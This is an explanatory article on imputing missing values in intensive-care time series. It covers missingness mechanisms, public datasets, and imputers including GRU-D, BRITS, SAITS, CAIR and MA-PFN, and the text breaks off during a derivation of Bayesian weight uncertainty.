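# Uncertainty-aware imputation of missing clinical time series and the reliability of medical AI

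## Why hospital records have gaps, and the terms used to describe them

Imputation means filling in a missing value with an estimate. Uncertainty-aware imputation is a family of statistical and machine-learning methods that also estimate how far off each filled-in value may be. In medicine, the incomplete records are mostly clinical time series, which are one patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements, ordered in time. Researchers use these series to train models that predict outcomes such as death or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Many of these models accept only a complete table of numbers, and a hospital record is almost never complete. One model, the imputer, therefore fills the gaps, and another, the downstream model, makes its prediction from the filled record. How far a clinician can trust that prediction depends partly on the estimated values.

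### One patient's record as a table

The table below covers eight hours of an invented intensive-care patient's stay. Heart rate (beats per minute) and mean blood pressure (millimetres of mercury, mmHg) come from bedside monitors. Lactate (mmol/L), which is measured from a blood sample, builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, so a rising level is a warning sign. A dash marks a missing value. Each of the last two columns lists entries for heart rate, blood pressure and lactate, in that order.

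| Hour | Heart rate | Mean blood pressure | Lactate | Mask | Hours since previous measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 74 | 1.8 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 95 | 72 | – | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 97 | – | – | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 108 | 63 | – | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 110 | 61 | 3.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 5 |
| 6 | 107 | 64 | – | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
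| 7 | 104 | 66 | – | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |

The mask is one where a measurement was recorded and zero where the value is missing. The final column counts the hours since the previous measurement of the same variable, starting from zero. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* (2016) introduced GRU-D, a neural network that takes the mask and the hour count as inputs alongside the measurements. The count matters because a heart rate from an hour ago is a fair guide to the present one, but a lactate from five hours ago is much less reliable.

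### Why values go missing

The blanks in the table have different causes. At hour 2 the blood-pressure sensor came loose, and at hour 3 the patient was in a scanner, away from the bedside monitor. The lactate column is mostly empty because nobody ordered the test for those hours.

Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, examined gaps in four continuously monitored variables (heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure) across 26,167 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Of these gaps, 53% lasted one hour and affected only one variable, while about 16% affected all four at once. From these patterns, the researchers inferred that the first kind probably occurred when a sensor slipped off and a nurse put it back, and the second when a patient left the bed for a procedure.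 Cleaning the data can create more gaps. The researchers removed impossible readings, such as an oxygen saturation above 100%, which left an hour blank if it had no other reading.

A laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues (2010), in *Testing bias in clinical databases*, state that laboratory testing in clinical practice "is never a random process". Sicker patients get more tests. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of a standard physical health scale, who have severe disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1.

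Specialised tests are rarer still. All 707 patients in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) had a recorded blood pressure, but more than 99% lacked creatinine clearance, C-reactive protein and homocysteine, which are not part of routine screening panels. A missing value can therefore be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) found in *Biases in electronic health record data* that the mere presence of a test order was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common tests.

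### The public datasets and their missing rates

Most of the data for this research comes from a handful of public databases. The PhysioNet 2012 set, which Silva, Moody and colleagues described in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality of ICU Patients*, holds the first 48 hours of 12,000 adult intensive-care stays, which competitors use to predict death in hospital. MIMIC-III covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV*, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) maintain, now covers 94,458 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2022. The eICU database contains about 200,000 stays from 208 hospitals across the United States. HiRID, from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, has the most frequent entries of the group, with one every two minutes for almost 34,000 admissions.

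Several of these datasets include data from the same Boston hospital. The PhysioNet 2012 stays come from MIMIC-II, an earlier MIMIC release, and the hospital also supplied part of PhysioNet 2019, a later competition set on sepsis. An imputer that does well on PhysioNet 2012, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV has therefore been tested on data from only one hospital.

Missing rates vary widely between studies, even for the same database. In *Bayesian Recurrent Framework for Missing Data Imputation and Prediction*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) represented both of their datasets as 48 hourly steps and reported 78% of values missing in PhysioNet 2012 and 48% in MIMIC-III. *Medical irregular multivariate time series forecasting* reports about 95.7% for MIMIC-III. For four monitored vital signs in MIMIC-IV, Poette and colleagues reported 3.8% missing, ranging from 2.7% for heart rate to 5.0% for mean blood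 pressure.

Most of this spread comes from the choice of variables. Guo and colleagues used 12 numerical features from MIMIC-III. For those data they cite *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark whose variables include bedside measures such as heart rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. The 95.7% figure refers to 96 variables. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) counted 26 laboratory tests among the 39 features in the PhysioNet 2019 set, and 25 of these tests were missing from more than 90% of patient-hours. The median gap between consecutive laboratory measurements was five hours, and the longest was 326 hours.

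The share of missing values also depends on the time step. Silva and colleagues found at least one creatinine value, a measure of kidney function, in 98.4% of the PhysioNet 2012 patients, but lactate in only 54.8% and troponin-I, a marker of heart damage, in 4.7%. Even if staff run a test once a day, it fills only two of 48 hourly cells and leaves 96% of them blank. In the invented patient's record, nine of the 24 hourly cells are empty, but grouping the hours into two four-hour blocks leaves none empty, because every variable has at least one value in each block. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026) uses four-hour blocks for laboratory tests and keeps only the latest result in each, so the coarser grid also discards some real measurements.

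Exclusion rules lower the rate of missing data further. Poette and colleagues dropped every stay with more than 16 missing hourly values, about a third of their 48-hour window. Their 3.8% is accurate for continuously monitored signs in well-monitored patients, but it would be a poor guide to how much data is missing for a model that relies on blood tests.

### Three ways for a value to be missing

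An imputer's errors depend heavily on why some values are missing and others are present, which the rate of missing values does not show. Statisticians classify these reasons using a system that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976.

Values are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the gaps have nothing to do with the patient. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dropped test tube. The lost results are a random sample of all results, so the remaining ones are representative.

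Despite its name, *missing at random* (MAR) means that missing and recorded values may differ systematically, but that other information in the record fully accounts for the difference. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with simulated blood pressures. Young people without heart disease had an average systolic pressure of 110 mmHg and an 80% chance of having no reading, while elderly people with heart disease averaged 135 mmHg and had a 10% chance. The missing pressures were therefore lower on average than the recorded ones. But among people of the same age and disease status, missing and recorded pressures had the same distribution, so an imputer that accounts for age and heart disease can fill the gaps without systematic error.

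Values are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance of a gap depends on the unrecorded value itself, even among patients whose recorded data are alike. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (Gao, Albu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patients who decline to rate their pain because it is severe. An imputation model that learns from the patients who did answer will then underestimate the missing scores.

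In symbols, *m* is the mask, *o* the observed values and *u* the unobserved ones. MCAR means P(*m* | *o*, *u*) = P(*m*), so the pattern of gaps is independent of all the values. MAR means P(*m* | *o*, *u*) = P(*m* | *o*), so the pattern doesn't depend on the unobserved values once the observed ones are known. Under MNAR, the pattern depends on the unobserved values even when the observed ones are known.

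### Why the data cannot separate MAR from MNAR

Suppose 100 patients have identical records apart from lactate. Sixty were tested, with 30 high results and 30 normal. If clinicians tested 60% of patients regardless of their lactate, about 20 of the 40 untested patients also had high lactate. If clinicians instead picked out patients who looked ill, and only five of the untested patients had high lactate, then they tested 30 of the 35 patients with high lactate (86%) and 30 of the 65 with normal lactate (46%). Both explanations produce the same record, so no analysis of it can favour one over the other, even though the first implies four times as many untested patients with high lactate.

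Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this holds in general. Any model of the values and the gaps together splits into three factors:

P(*o*, *u*, *m*) = P(*m*) × P(*o* | *m*) × P(*u* | *o*, *m*)

The first two factors can be estimated from the data. They describe how often each pattern of gaps occurs and what the observed values look like within it. The third describes the unobserved values within each pattern and depends only on the modeller's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues fit an MNAR model, keep its first two factors, and replace the third with P(*u* | *o*), the fitted model's distribution of the unobserved values when the pattern of gaps is ignored. They show that this substitution is precisely what MAR requires. The resulting MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well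 as the original MNAR model but predicts different missing values.

An analyst can test for MCAR, as Cowley and colleagues note, but has to argue for MAR from knowledge of how the hospital works. *Informative Missingness to Generate Irregular Clinical Time Series* (2026) describes the laboratory gaps in a MIMIC-III benchmark as MNAR-like, because they reflect clinicians' decisions and the patient's physiology. *MANNERS*, another 2026 paper, calls the gaps in a MIMIC-IV extract MAR, because the decision to order a test depends on things such as blood pressure and coma score, which are in the data. Both papers attribute the gaps to clinicians' decisions, but they disagree about whether the data include what the clinicians saw. For example, the data would include the falling blood pressure that led a doctor to order a lactate test, but not mottled skin that nobody wrote down. Adding more variables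 makes MAR more plausible but cannot prove it.

Most imputers learn from recorded values and apply what they learned to the gaps, which is safe under MAR. In the lactate example, such an imputer would learn that half of these patients have high lactate and fill the 40 blanks accordingly. If the clinicians had picked out the ill patients, its estimates would be wrong in a consistent direction, and more data of the same kind would not correct them.

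### Measures of error and prediction

Since nobody knows the true value behind a real gap, researchers hide some measured values, fill them in with the imputer, and compare its estimates with the hidden values. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging and then takes the square root, so large errors count more. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2 and 14 mmHg give an MAE of 5 mmHg and an RMSE of 7.2 mmHg.

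Two other measures evaluate the downstream model. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all possible alarm thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the frequency of the outcome, so a low score can still be well above chance. In the hourly sepsis data of Siddappa and colleagues, guessing would score 0.0179, and the best of ten methods reached 0.068.

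### What a filled record no longer shows

Suppose an imputer fills the gaps in the invented patient's table by carrying the last measurement forward, a rule that many hospitals and researchers use. The completed table keeps the measured value where the mask is one and uses the imputer's value where it is zero. All 24 cells now contain a number, with nothing to distinguish the 15 measurements from the nine estimates. Lactate is listed as 1.8 from hour 0 to hour 4. But by hour 4 the heart rate had climbed and the blood pressure had dropped, and an hour later the laboratory reported a lactate of 3.9, so the 1.8 at hour 4 was very likely wrong. A downstream model that receives only the completed table gives that estimate the same weight as the 1.8 measured from the blood sample at hour 0.

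Austin, White and colleagues (2021) warn in *Missing Data in Clinical Research* that filling gaps with the average can bias results and make confidence intervals artificially narrow. The intervals narrow because the analysis treats the filled-in values as if they had been observed.

Giving the downstream model the mask along with the completed table partly fixes this, because the model can then distinguish estimates from measurements. But the mask contains only ones and zeros, so it marks the lactate at hour 4 as an estimate without showing whether that estimate is off by 0.1 or by 2.

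## How a neural network fills the gaps

### Simple fills

The simplest imputers are fixed rules, such as carrying the last value forward. A mean fill instead uses the variable's average over all the training patients, and linear interpolation draws a straight line between the measurements on either side of the gap. If the average lactate among the training patients is 2.0 mmol/L, the rules give these values for the invented patient at hour 4:

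| Rule | Calculation | Lactate at hour 4 (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fill | average of training patients | 2.0 |
| Last value carried forward | result from hour 0 | 1.8 |
| Linear interpolation | 1.8 + 4/5 × (3.9 − 1.8) | 3.5 |

All three rules use only lactate results, so the patient's rising heart rate and falling blood pressure don't affect their estimates. Interpolation gives the most plausible estimate only because it uses the result from hour 5. It can't fill hours 6 and 7 because there is no later result to draw a line to.

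### GRU-D: from the last value towards the average

GRU-D combines the first two rules. It is a recurrent neural network, so it processes the record one hour at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the record so far. Each hour, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current inputs.

When a value is missing, GRU-D fills in a weighted average of the last measurement and the training mean. The weight on the last measurement is

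γ = exp(−max(0, *w*δ + *b*))

where δ is the number of hours since that measurement, and *w* and *b* are parameters that the network learns. The maximum keeps γ between 0 and 1, and a positive *w* makes it shrink as time passes. The filled value is then

γ × last value + (1 − γ) × mean

Suppose a patient's last lactate was 4.0 mmol/L, the mean is 2.0 and γ is 0.6. The filled value is then 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.2 mmol/L. With *b* = 0 and *w* = 0.102, γ takes five hours to fall to 0.6. After ten hours, γ is 0.36 and the filled value is 2.7. After a day, the filled value is about 2.2, close to the mean.

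*Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values* justifies this drift with homeostasis, the body's tendency to return to its normal state. Each variable has its own decay rate. In a model trained to predict death in PhysioNet 2012, γ hardly changed over time for most variables, but it fell steeply for a few, including temperature, breathing rate and the acidity of arterial blood, so old readings of these counted for little. GRU-D also decays the hidden state, so older information fades there too.

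The formula always produces a value between the last measurement and the mean. For the invented patient, every filled lactate before hour 5 would lie between 1.8 and 2.0, however alarming the other signs. GRU-D's risk prediction can still respond to the falling blood pressure, because the hidden state includes it. The formula also needs a last measurement, and *In-Advance Prediction of Pressure Ulcers via Deep-Learning-Based Robust Missing Value Imputation* points out that there is none when a variable's first value is missing, which is common in sparse records.

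GRU-D learns its decay rates by predicting an outcome such as death, so training favours rates that improve that prediction, even if they make the filled-in lactate values less accurate. Its designers state that they did not build it to fill gaps and that it can't be used directly without outcome labels.

### BRITS: estimates that become inputs

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BRITS*, trained a recurrent network to estimate the missing values themselves. BRITS stands for Bidirectional Recurrent Imputation for Time Series. In its basic form, it goes through four steps at each hour *t*:

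1. It estimates every variable from the previous hidden state: x̂ₜ = Wₓhₜ₋₁ + bₓ.
2. It keeps the measured values and puts its own estimates in the gaps: xᶜₜ = mₜ ⊙ xₜ + (1 − mₜ) ⊙ x̂ₜ.
3. It computes a decay factor γₜ from the hours since each variable's last measurement, with the same formula as GRU-D.
4. It updates the hidden state: hₜ = σ(W_h[hₜ₋₁ ⊙ γₜ] + U_h[xᶜₜ ∘ mₜ] + b_h).

*m* is the mask, and the *W*, *U* and *b* terms are parameters the network learns. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, ∘ joins them end to end, and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replaced the simple update in step 4 with a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, a recurrent design that is easier to train on long sequences.

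These steps estimate hour 4 from earlier hours only. The full version of BRITS also computes a second estimate from the other variables in the same hour and blends the two. For example, if the lactate estimate is 2.0 from the patient's history and 3.5 from the current heart rate and blood pressure, and the second estimate has a weight of 0.6, the filled value is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.9. The network learns to set this weight from the mask and the time gaps. On PhysioNet 2012, adding the same-hour estimate to the basic version cut the mean absolute error from 0.395 to 0.300 standard deviations.

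BRITS also runs a second network with the same equations from the last hour to the first, so that it estimates each value from the hours after it. During training, a penalty on the squared difference keeps the forward and backward estimates close, and the final estimate is their average. In a version without the same-hour estimate, adding the backward pass reduced the error from 0.395 to 0.361, a smaller gain than the one from using the other variables.

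A neural network learns from its errors, but the error in an estimate can't be measured when the true value is missing. BRITS uses the errors at later measurements instead. Suppose hours 5, 6 and 7 are missing but hour 8 was measured. The estimates for the missing hours feed into the estimate for hour 8, so if that estimate is wrong, the training algorithm traces part of the error back to them. Cao and colleagues tested a version that blocked this path by treating filled values as constants. Its error on held-out data fell quickly for about 20 rounds of training, but then the model began to overfit, fitting the training data at the expense of new data.

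BRITS is still in use. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) applies it to athletes' self-tracking records but warns that it needs a lot of data and is hard to interpret.

### How an early wrong fill spreads

Because each estimate becomes an input to the next, an error at the start of a gap affects the rest of the gap. In an imputer much simpler than BRITS, which estimates each hour's lactate as *a* times the previous hour's, an error of 0.5 mmol/L in the first fill adds an error of 0.5 × *a*ᵏ to the fill *k* hours later. After five hours, that error grows to 0.81 if *a* = 1.1 and shrinks to 0.30 if *a* = 0.9. The learned weights in BRITS play the same role as *a* and can make an error grow or fade. Errors can also pass between variables, since a blood pressure that BRITS fills in too high at hour 3 contributes to its lactate estimate for that hour.

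Cao and colleagues call this problem "bias exploding" and propose the backward pass as a partial remedy. In a long gap, the forward estimate has drifted furthest from a real measurement by the end of the gap, and the backward estimate by the start. BRITS still weights the two equally throughout, so an estimate made one hour from a measurement counts no more than one made ten hours away.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Attention Recurrent Neural Network for Heterogeneous Time Series Imputation*, Qian, Ibrahim and Dobson (2024) argue that simply stacking recurrent layers amplifies the errors that missing values cause. Their model extends BRITS by giving every layer the original incomplete record as well as information from the layer below. It trained reliably with up to ten layers, and it also has a Bayesian version.

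Qian and colleagues also object to training BRITS on imputation and outcome prediction together, which Cao and colleagues did because they believed the outcome labels would improve the filled values. Qian and colleagues argue that a coarse label such as death may depend on different parts of the record from those needed to estimate one missing value, so they train their own model on imputation alone.

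### CATSI: a summary of the whole patient

A recurrent network tends to rely most on nearby hours. Two patients may have the same blood pressure over the past three hours, even though one has long-standing high blood pressure and the other's is usually normal. Their next readings may well differ. Yin and colleagues designed CATSI (Context-Aware Time Series Imputation) to account for such differences. *Bayes-CATSI* (Kulkarni and Chandra, 2024) describes how CATSI works before presenting a Bayesian version.

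CATSI first fills every gap with a rough estimate from GRU-D's decay formula. It then computes a context vector, a short list of numbers that summarises the patient's state across the record. CATSI uses this vector to compute the starting states of its forward and backward LSTMs, whereas BRITS starts each pass with a hidden state of zeros. CATSI also feeds the vector to the LSTMs at every hour, alongside the measurements. The estimate for each hour combines the forward state from just before it with the backward state from just after it.

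A separate part of the network estimates each variable from the others, much as BRITS does, and a final fusion layer merges the two estimates. The context vector is most useful when a patient's usual level differs from the average of all the training patients, because GRU-D's formula would move its estimates towards that average over a long gap.

### SAITS: comparing all hours at once

Du, Cote and Liu (2022), in *SAITS*, dropped the hour-by-hour loop altogether. Their imputer uses self-attention, the mechanism behind Transformers, the type of network that large language models are built on. The network converts each hour's data into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores every pair of hours by how well the query of one matches the key of the other, and uses the scores to decide how much each hour contributes to the estimate for another:

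Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the hours, and d is the length of each key. The softmax function turns the scores for each hour into positive weights that add up to one. For lactate at hour 4, the weights might be large for hours 0 and 5, when the laboratory measured lactate, and small for the other hours.

SAITS makes one change to this mechanism. It sets each hour's score with itself to minus one billion before applying the softmax, which brings that weight to practically zero. Each hour's estimate then has to come from the other hours, so the network can't copy its input. The drawback is that the blood pressure at hour 4 no longer feeds directly into the lactate estimate for hour 4, whereas BRITS has a separate component that uses other measurements from the same hour.

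In SAITS, one attention block makes a first set of estimates and fills the gaps with them. A second block starts from the filled record and estimates everything again. SAITS then combines the two sets, using weights that depend on the mask and the attention scores. Errors from the first block can enter the second, but only once, while a recurrent imputer passes its errors on at every hour of the gap.

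### Training by hiding known values

Researchers hide measured values to train an imputer as well as to test it. In training, they adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error on the hidden values. Du and colleagues hide a random 20% of the measured values in each batch of training records. They also train the network to reproduce the values left visible.

Hiding some of the measured values during training turned out to be essential. When Du and colleagues trained an ordinary Transformer only to reproduce visible values, it soon did so far more accurately than BRITS, but its error on hidden values rose from the start of training. The visible values were already in the network's input, and nothing in the training penalised it for what it put in the gaps. BRITS avoids this problem without extra hiding because it makes its history-based estimate for each hour before that hour's measurements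 enter the network.

The choice of which values to hide also matters. Du and colleagues pick them independently at random, so the hidden values are MCAR and most have measured neighbours, whereas real gaps often last for hours. In *Curriculum-Aware Interpolate-then-Refine*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network twice on the same arterial blood pressure data, using different artificial gaps each time. When trained with gaps modelled on those in glucose monitoring, the network was less accurate than linear interpolation in two of three tests, but it was more accurate in all three when trained with a broad mixture of single missing points and longer blocks.

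No hiding scheme removes the problem of informative gaps, however, because researchers can only hide a lactate that somebody measured.

### Why unusual values are pulled towards ordinary ones

Suppose 100 patients have identical recorded data, but their hidden lactate values are 1.5 for 80 of them and 6.0 for the other 20. Because the recorded data are identical, the imputer must give all 100 patients the same value, *c*. The best choice of *c* depends on the error measure used in training.

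With squared error, the average penalty is 0.8(*c* − 1.5)² + 0.2(*c* − 6.0)², which is smallest at *c* = 2.4, the mean of the group. This holds in general. If X is the missing value and *o* the observed data, then

E[(X − *c*)² | *o*] = Var(X | *o*) + (E[X | *o*] − *c*)²

The first term on the right is the spread of X among patients with the same observed data, and it does not depend on *c*. The second term is zero only when *c* equals the conditional mean E[X | *o*], the average of X among those patients.

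Minimizing the absolute error gives the median. Raising *c* from 1.5 to 1.6 moves it 0.1 closer to the 20 high values but 0.1 further from the 80 normal ones, which increases the average error by 0.06, so 1.5 is the best choice. In general, the error is lowest when as many values lie above *c* as below it.

Neither estimate is right for the 20 sick patients. No patient in the group has a lactate of 2.4, and 1.5 makes all 20 look normal. BRITS and SAITS train on absolute error, so a dangerous value that occurs in fewer than half of similar patients may not affect their estimates at all. More patients of the same kind would not help, because 1.5 and 2.4 already minimize the two error measures. Better estimates would require further information that separates the sick patients from the others.

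The filled values also vary too little. The total variance of X splits into two parts:

Var(X) = Var(E[X | *o*]) + E[Var(X | *o*)]

Conditional means reproduce the variation between patients with different recorded data but lose the variation among patients whose records look the same. The true lactates of the 100 patients have a standard deviation of 1.8, while that of the filled-in values is zero.

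The same flattening appears in practice. Huang and colleagues plotted several imputers' estimates for long gaps in glucose readings. Once a gap covered a whole rise and fall, every method produced a nearly flat line.

*Imputation of Unknown Missingness in Sparse Electronic Health Records* (Han, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) extends the result on squared error to records that don't reliably show which values are missing. In a list of diagnosis codes, for example, a zero for diabetes can mean either that the patient doesn't have diabetes or that the diagnosis is missing from the record. The paper proves that, for such records, the estimate with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of the recorded value and the conditional mean. The weight on the recorded value is the probability that it is correct.

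### Measurements from after the gap

BRITS, CATSI, SAITS and linear interpolation all use measurements taken after the gap. This is acceptable in a study of old records, where data from the whole stay are available. But a doctor who wants a risk score at hour 4 can't use the lactate of 3.9, because the laboratory won't report it for another hour.

In *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness*, Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2026) divide 20 imputers into two groups. Time-causal methods use only past data and can run during care, while the others can also use later data and suit retrospective studies. Linear interpolation performed best in their tests with realistic gaps. Because it needs the measurement after the gap, this result applies to retrospective work and is weak evidence about live predictions.

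Ignoring the distinction can make a prediction model look better than it is. If researchers use BRITS to fill the gaps in an entire stay and then test a model's prediction at hour 4, the filled lactate value at hour 4 already reflects the result from hour 5. The model's input therefore already contains some information about the decline it is meant to predict.

A hospital could run BRITS on the record up to the present hour, but the most recent gaps would have no measurements after them. The backward network would start at the present hour with a hidden state of zeros, so it would add almost no patient-specific information about these gaps. They matter most for a live prediction, but accuracy measured on complete stays would overstate how well BRITS fills them. The developers would have to retrain and retest the imputer on records that stop at the moment of prediction.

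The solution is simpler when the prediction comes at the end of a fixed observation period. A bidirectional imputer can then use every measurement from that period, because all of them are in the past. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, published in November 2026, takes this approach and gives neither its imputer nor its prediction model any laboratory value from after the period. Its imputer also fills in every test on every measurement day, which sets the missing indicators to "present" throughout, so the prediction model has no information about which tests doctors ordered.

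GRU-D needs no such precaution because it uses only past measurements and the training mean. On MIMIC-III, it could update its prediction of death as data arrived. Its AUROC was around 0.7 in the first 12 hours and rose as the record grew.

### Interpolate, then refine

GRU-D, BRITS, CATSI and SAITS all date from before 2025. In a 2025 benchmark on clinical signals with realistic gaps, Toye and colleagues found that linear interpolation beat every neural imputer they tested. Huang and colleagues responded in August 2026 with CAIR, which starts from interpolation and learns to correct it.

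In CAIR, a bidirectional recurrent network first draws a smooth base curve through the whole signal, and a Transformer then computes a correction to add to it. CAIR repeats the correction over three passes, each starting from the previous result. This brings back the feedback that SAITS had limited, but CAIR labels its filled-in values at every pass so that the network can distinguish them from measurements.

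Training minimizes the squared error on hidden values, with the most weight on the final pass, plus a separate penalty for errors in the base curve. Without this penalty, the average error on glucose rose by 22.5%, and CAIR did worse than linear interpolation.

On glucose readings, the full model's error was 9% below that of linear interpolation when points were missing at random, and 19% below when the gaps fell on unusually high or low values. It also preserved more of the information that clinicians use. Huang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the time arterial pressure spent within, above and below its normal range, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than filling the gaps with the mean. With gaps at extreme pressures, linear interpolation scored 0.14 and CAIR scored 0.64.

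CAIR's advantage depends on the signal and the length of the gap. For glucose gaps of 15 minutes, a classical smooth curve was slightly more accurate than CAIR, and for heart rate in MIMIC-III, linear interpolation was as good or better. In a separate wearable dataset, CAIR did worse than linear interpolation on heart rate and breathing rate when it had only the signal itself, but did better when it also had other data such as step counts and sleep state. The extra data made no difference for glucose. Huang and colleagues conclude that other signals help when something outside the signal's own history drives it, as exercise drives heart rate. They also consider it unrealistic to fill glucose gaps longer than about an hour, because the readings at either end may contain no trace of what happened in between.

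### Learning from synthetic patients

*Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series*, from November 2026, changes what the imputer trains on. Its model, MA-PFN, learns to fill gaps in synthetic patients and then applies that skill to real ones. The work covers 13 common laboratory tests and proceeds in three stages:

1. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, trains on 8,267 admissions from MIMIC-III. It learns the laboratory values and the mask together, so a synthetic patient has both plausible results and a plausible pattern of testing.
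2. The researchers generate many synthetic admissions, hide some of the values, and train a Transformer to predict them from the rest of the record and its mask.
3. For a real patient, the Transformer fills the gaps in a single calculation. It needs no retraining, even at a new hospital.

The researchers also trained the same Transformer directly on real MIMIC-III admissions, and it did almost as well as MA-PFN on other patients from that database. On the eICU hospitals, however, MA-PFN's error was 13% lower, so the synthetic training mainly helped the model transfer to other hospitals. In a separate experiment, they generated the synthetic values and masks independently, which broke the link between a patient's condition and the tests that doctors order. The error on MIMIC-III then rose from 0.193 to 0.238 of each test's range, almost as high as linear interpolation's 0.243.

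MA-PFN can also work without future measurements. After further training on synthetic forecasting tasks, it predicts a patient's third week of results from the first two. The researchers tested this on past records and have not shown that it helps in live care.

MA-PFN outputs a mean and a variance for each missing value. An imputer trained on squared error that outputs only a point estimate would output 2.4 both for a patient whose lactate is almost certainly near 2.4 and for one from the group of 100, whose lactate is either 1.5 or 6.0. MA-PFN can give the second patient a larger variance, but a single bell curve centered on 2.4 still can't show that the two likely values are 1.5 and 6.0.

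MA-PFN's estimates still depend on which tests doctors chose to order, even though it trains on synthetic patients. The diffusion model learns laboratory values only from cells with a real measurement, and the Transformer is trained to predict only cells that the synthetic mask marks as measured. Estimating a lactate that nobody ordered therefore still requires assuming that the result would have resembled those of tested patients with similar records.

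## How a posterior over the weights is learned and what it adds

### From one set of weights to a distribution

Training an imputer such as BRITS produces one value for each weight (a parameter that the network learns). Many other settings of the weights would fit the training records almost as well. Networks with those settings would fill a gap in a typical patient's record with similar values, but for an unusual patient, one might estimate a missing blood pressure at 58 mmHg and another at 74. A hospital that keeps only one network can't see this difference.

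A Bayesian imputer keeps the alternatives and gives each a probability. If W is the full set of weights and D the training records, Bayes' rule gives the posterior over the weights:

p(W | D) ∝ p(D | W) × p(W)

The prior, p(W), describes which weights are plausible before training. The likelihood, p(D | W), measures how well a network with weights W fits the records, D. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) relates these terms to ordinary training. Minimising the error alone finds the weights with the highest likelihood. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, finds the peak of the posterior under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior. Both methods return a single set of weights and discard the width of the distribution around it.

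To fill a gap, a Bayesian imputer averages over the posterior. Let *x* be the missing value and *o* everything observed about the patient, including the mask. Then

p(*x* | *o*, D) = ∫ p(*x*, W | *o*, D) dW = ∫ p(*x* | *o*, W, D) p(W | *o*, D) dW = ∫ p(*x* | *o*, W) p(W | D) dW

The first step sums the joint probability of *x* and the weights over every possible setting of the weights, and the second splits that joint probability into two factors. The last step assumes that the training records give no further information about this patient once the weights are fixed, and that the patient's own incomplete record does not change the posterior over the weights. The result is the predictive distribution of the missing value.

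An imputer with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it estimates blood pressure as the average pressure plus *w* times the number of beats by which the patient's heart rate exceeds the average. The prior for *w* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. There are 36 training patients, each with a heart rate ten beats from the average, and their pressures scatter around the true line with an SD of 6 mmHg. The posterior variance of *w* is then

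1 / (1/1² + 36 × 10²/6²) = 1/101

so its SD is about 0.1 mmHg per beat. For a new patient whose heart rate is ten beats above average, uncertainty about *w* contributes an SD of 1 mmHg to the estimate. For one whose heart rate is 60 beats above average, far from any training patient, it contributes 6. Four times as many training patients would halve both figures, but individual pressures would still scatter by 6 mmHg.

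### Bayes by Backprop

The posterior has an exact formula here because the model is a straight line with one weight. A neural network may have hundreds of thousands of weights that interact in nonlinear ways, and nobody can compute the integral. Blundell and colleagues therefore replace the true posterior with a simpler distribution, q(W | θ), and adjust θ to bring q close to it. In the usual version of their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, each weight has its own independent Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and θ contains every μ and σ. Such a q is called a factorised, or mean-field, Gaussian.

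Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Applying Bayes' rule to the true posterior gives

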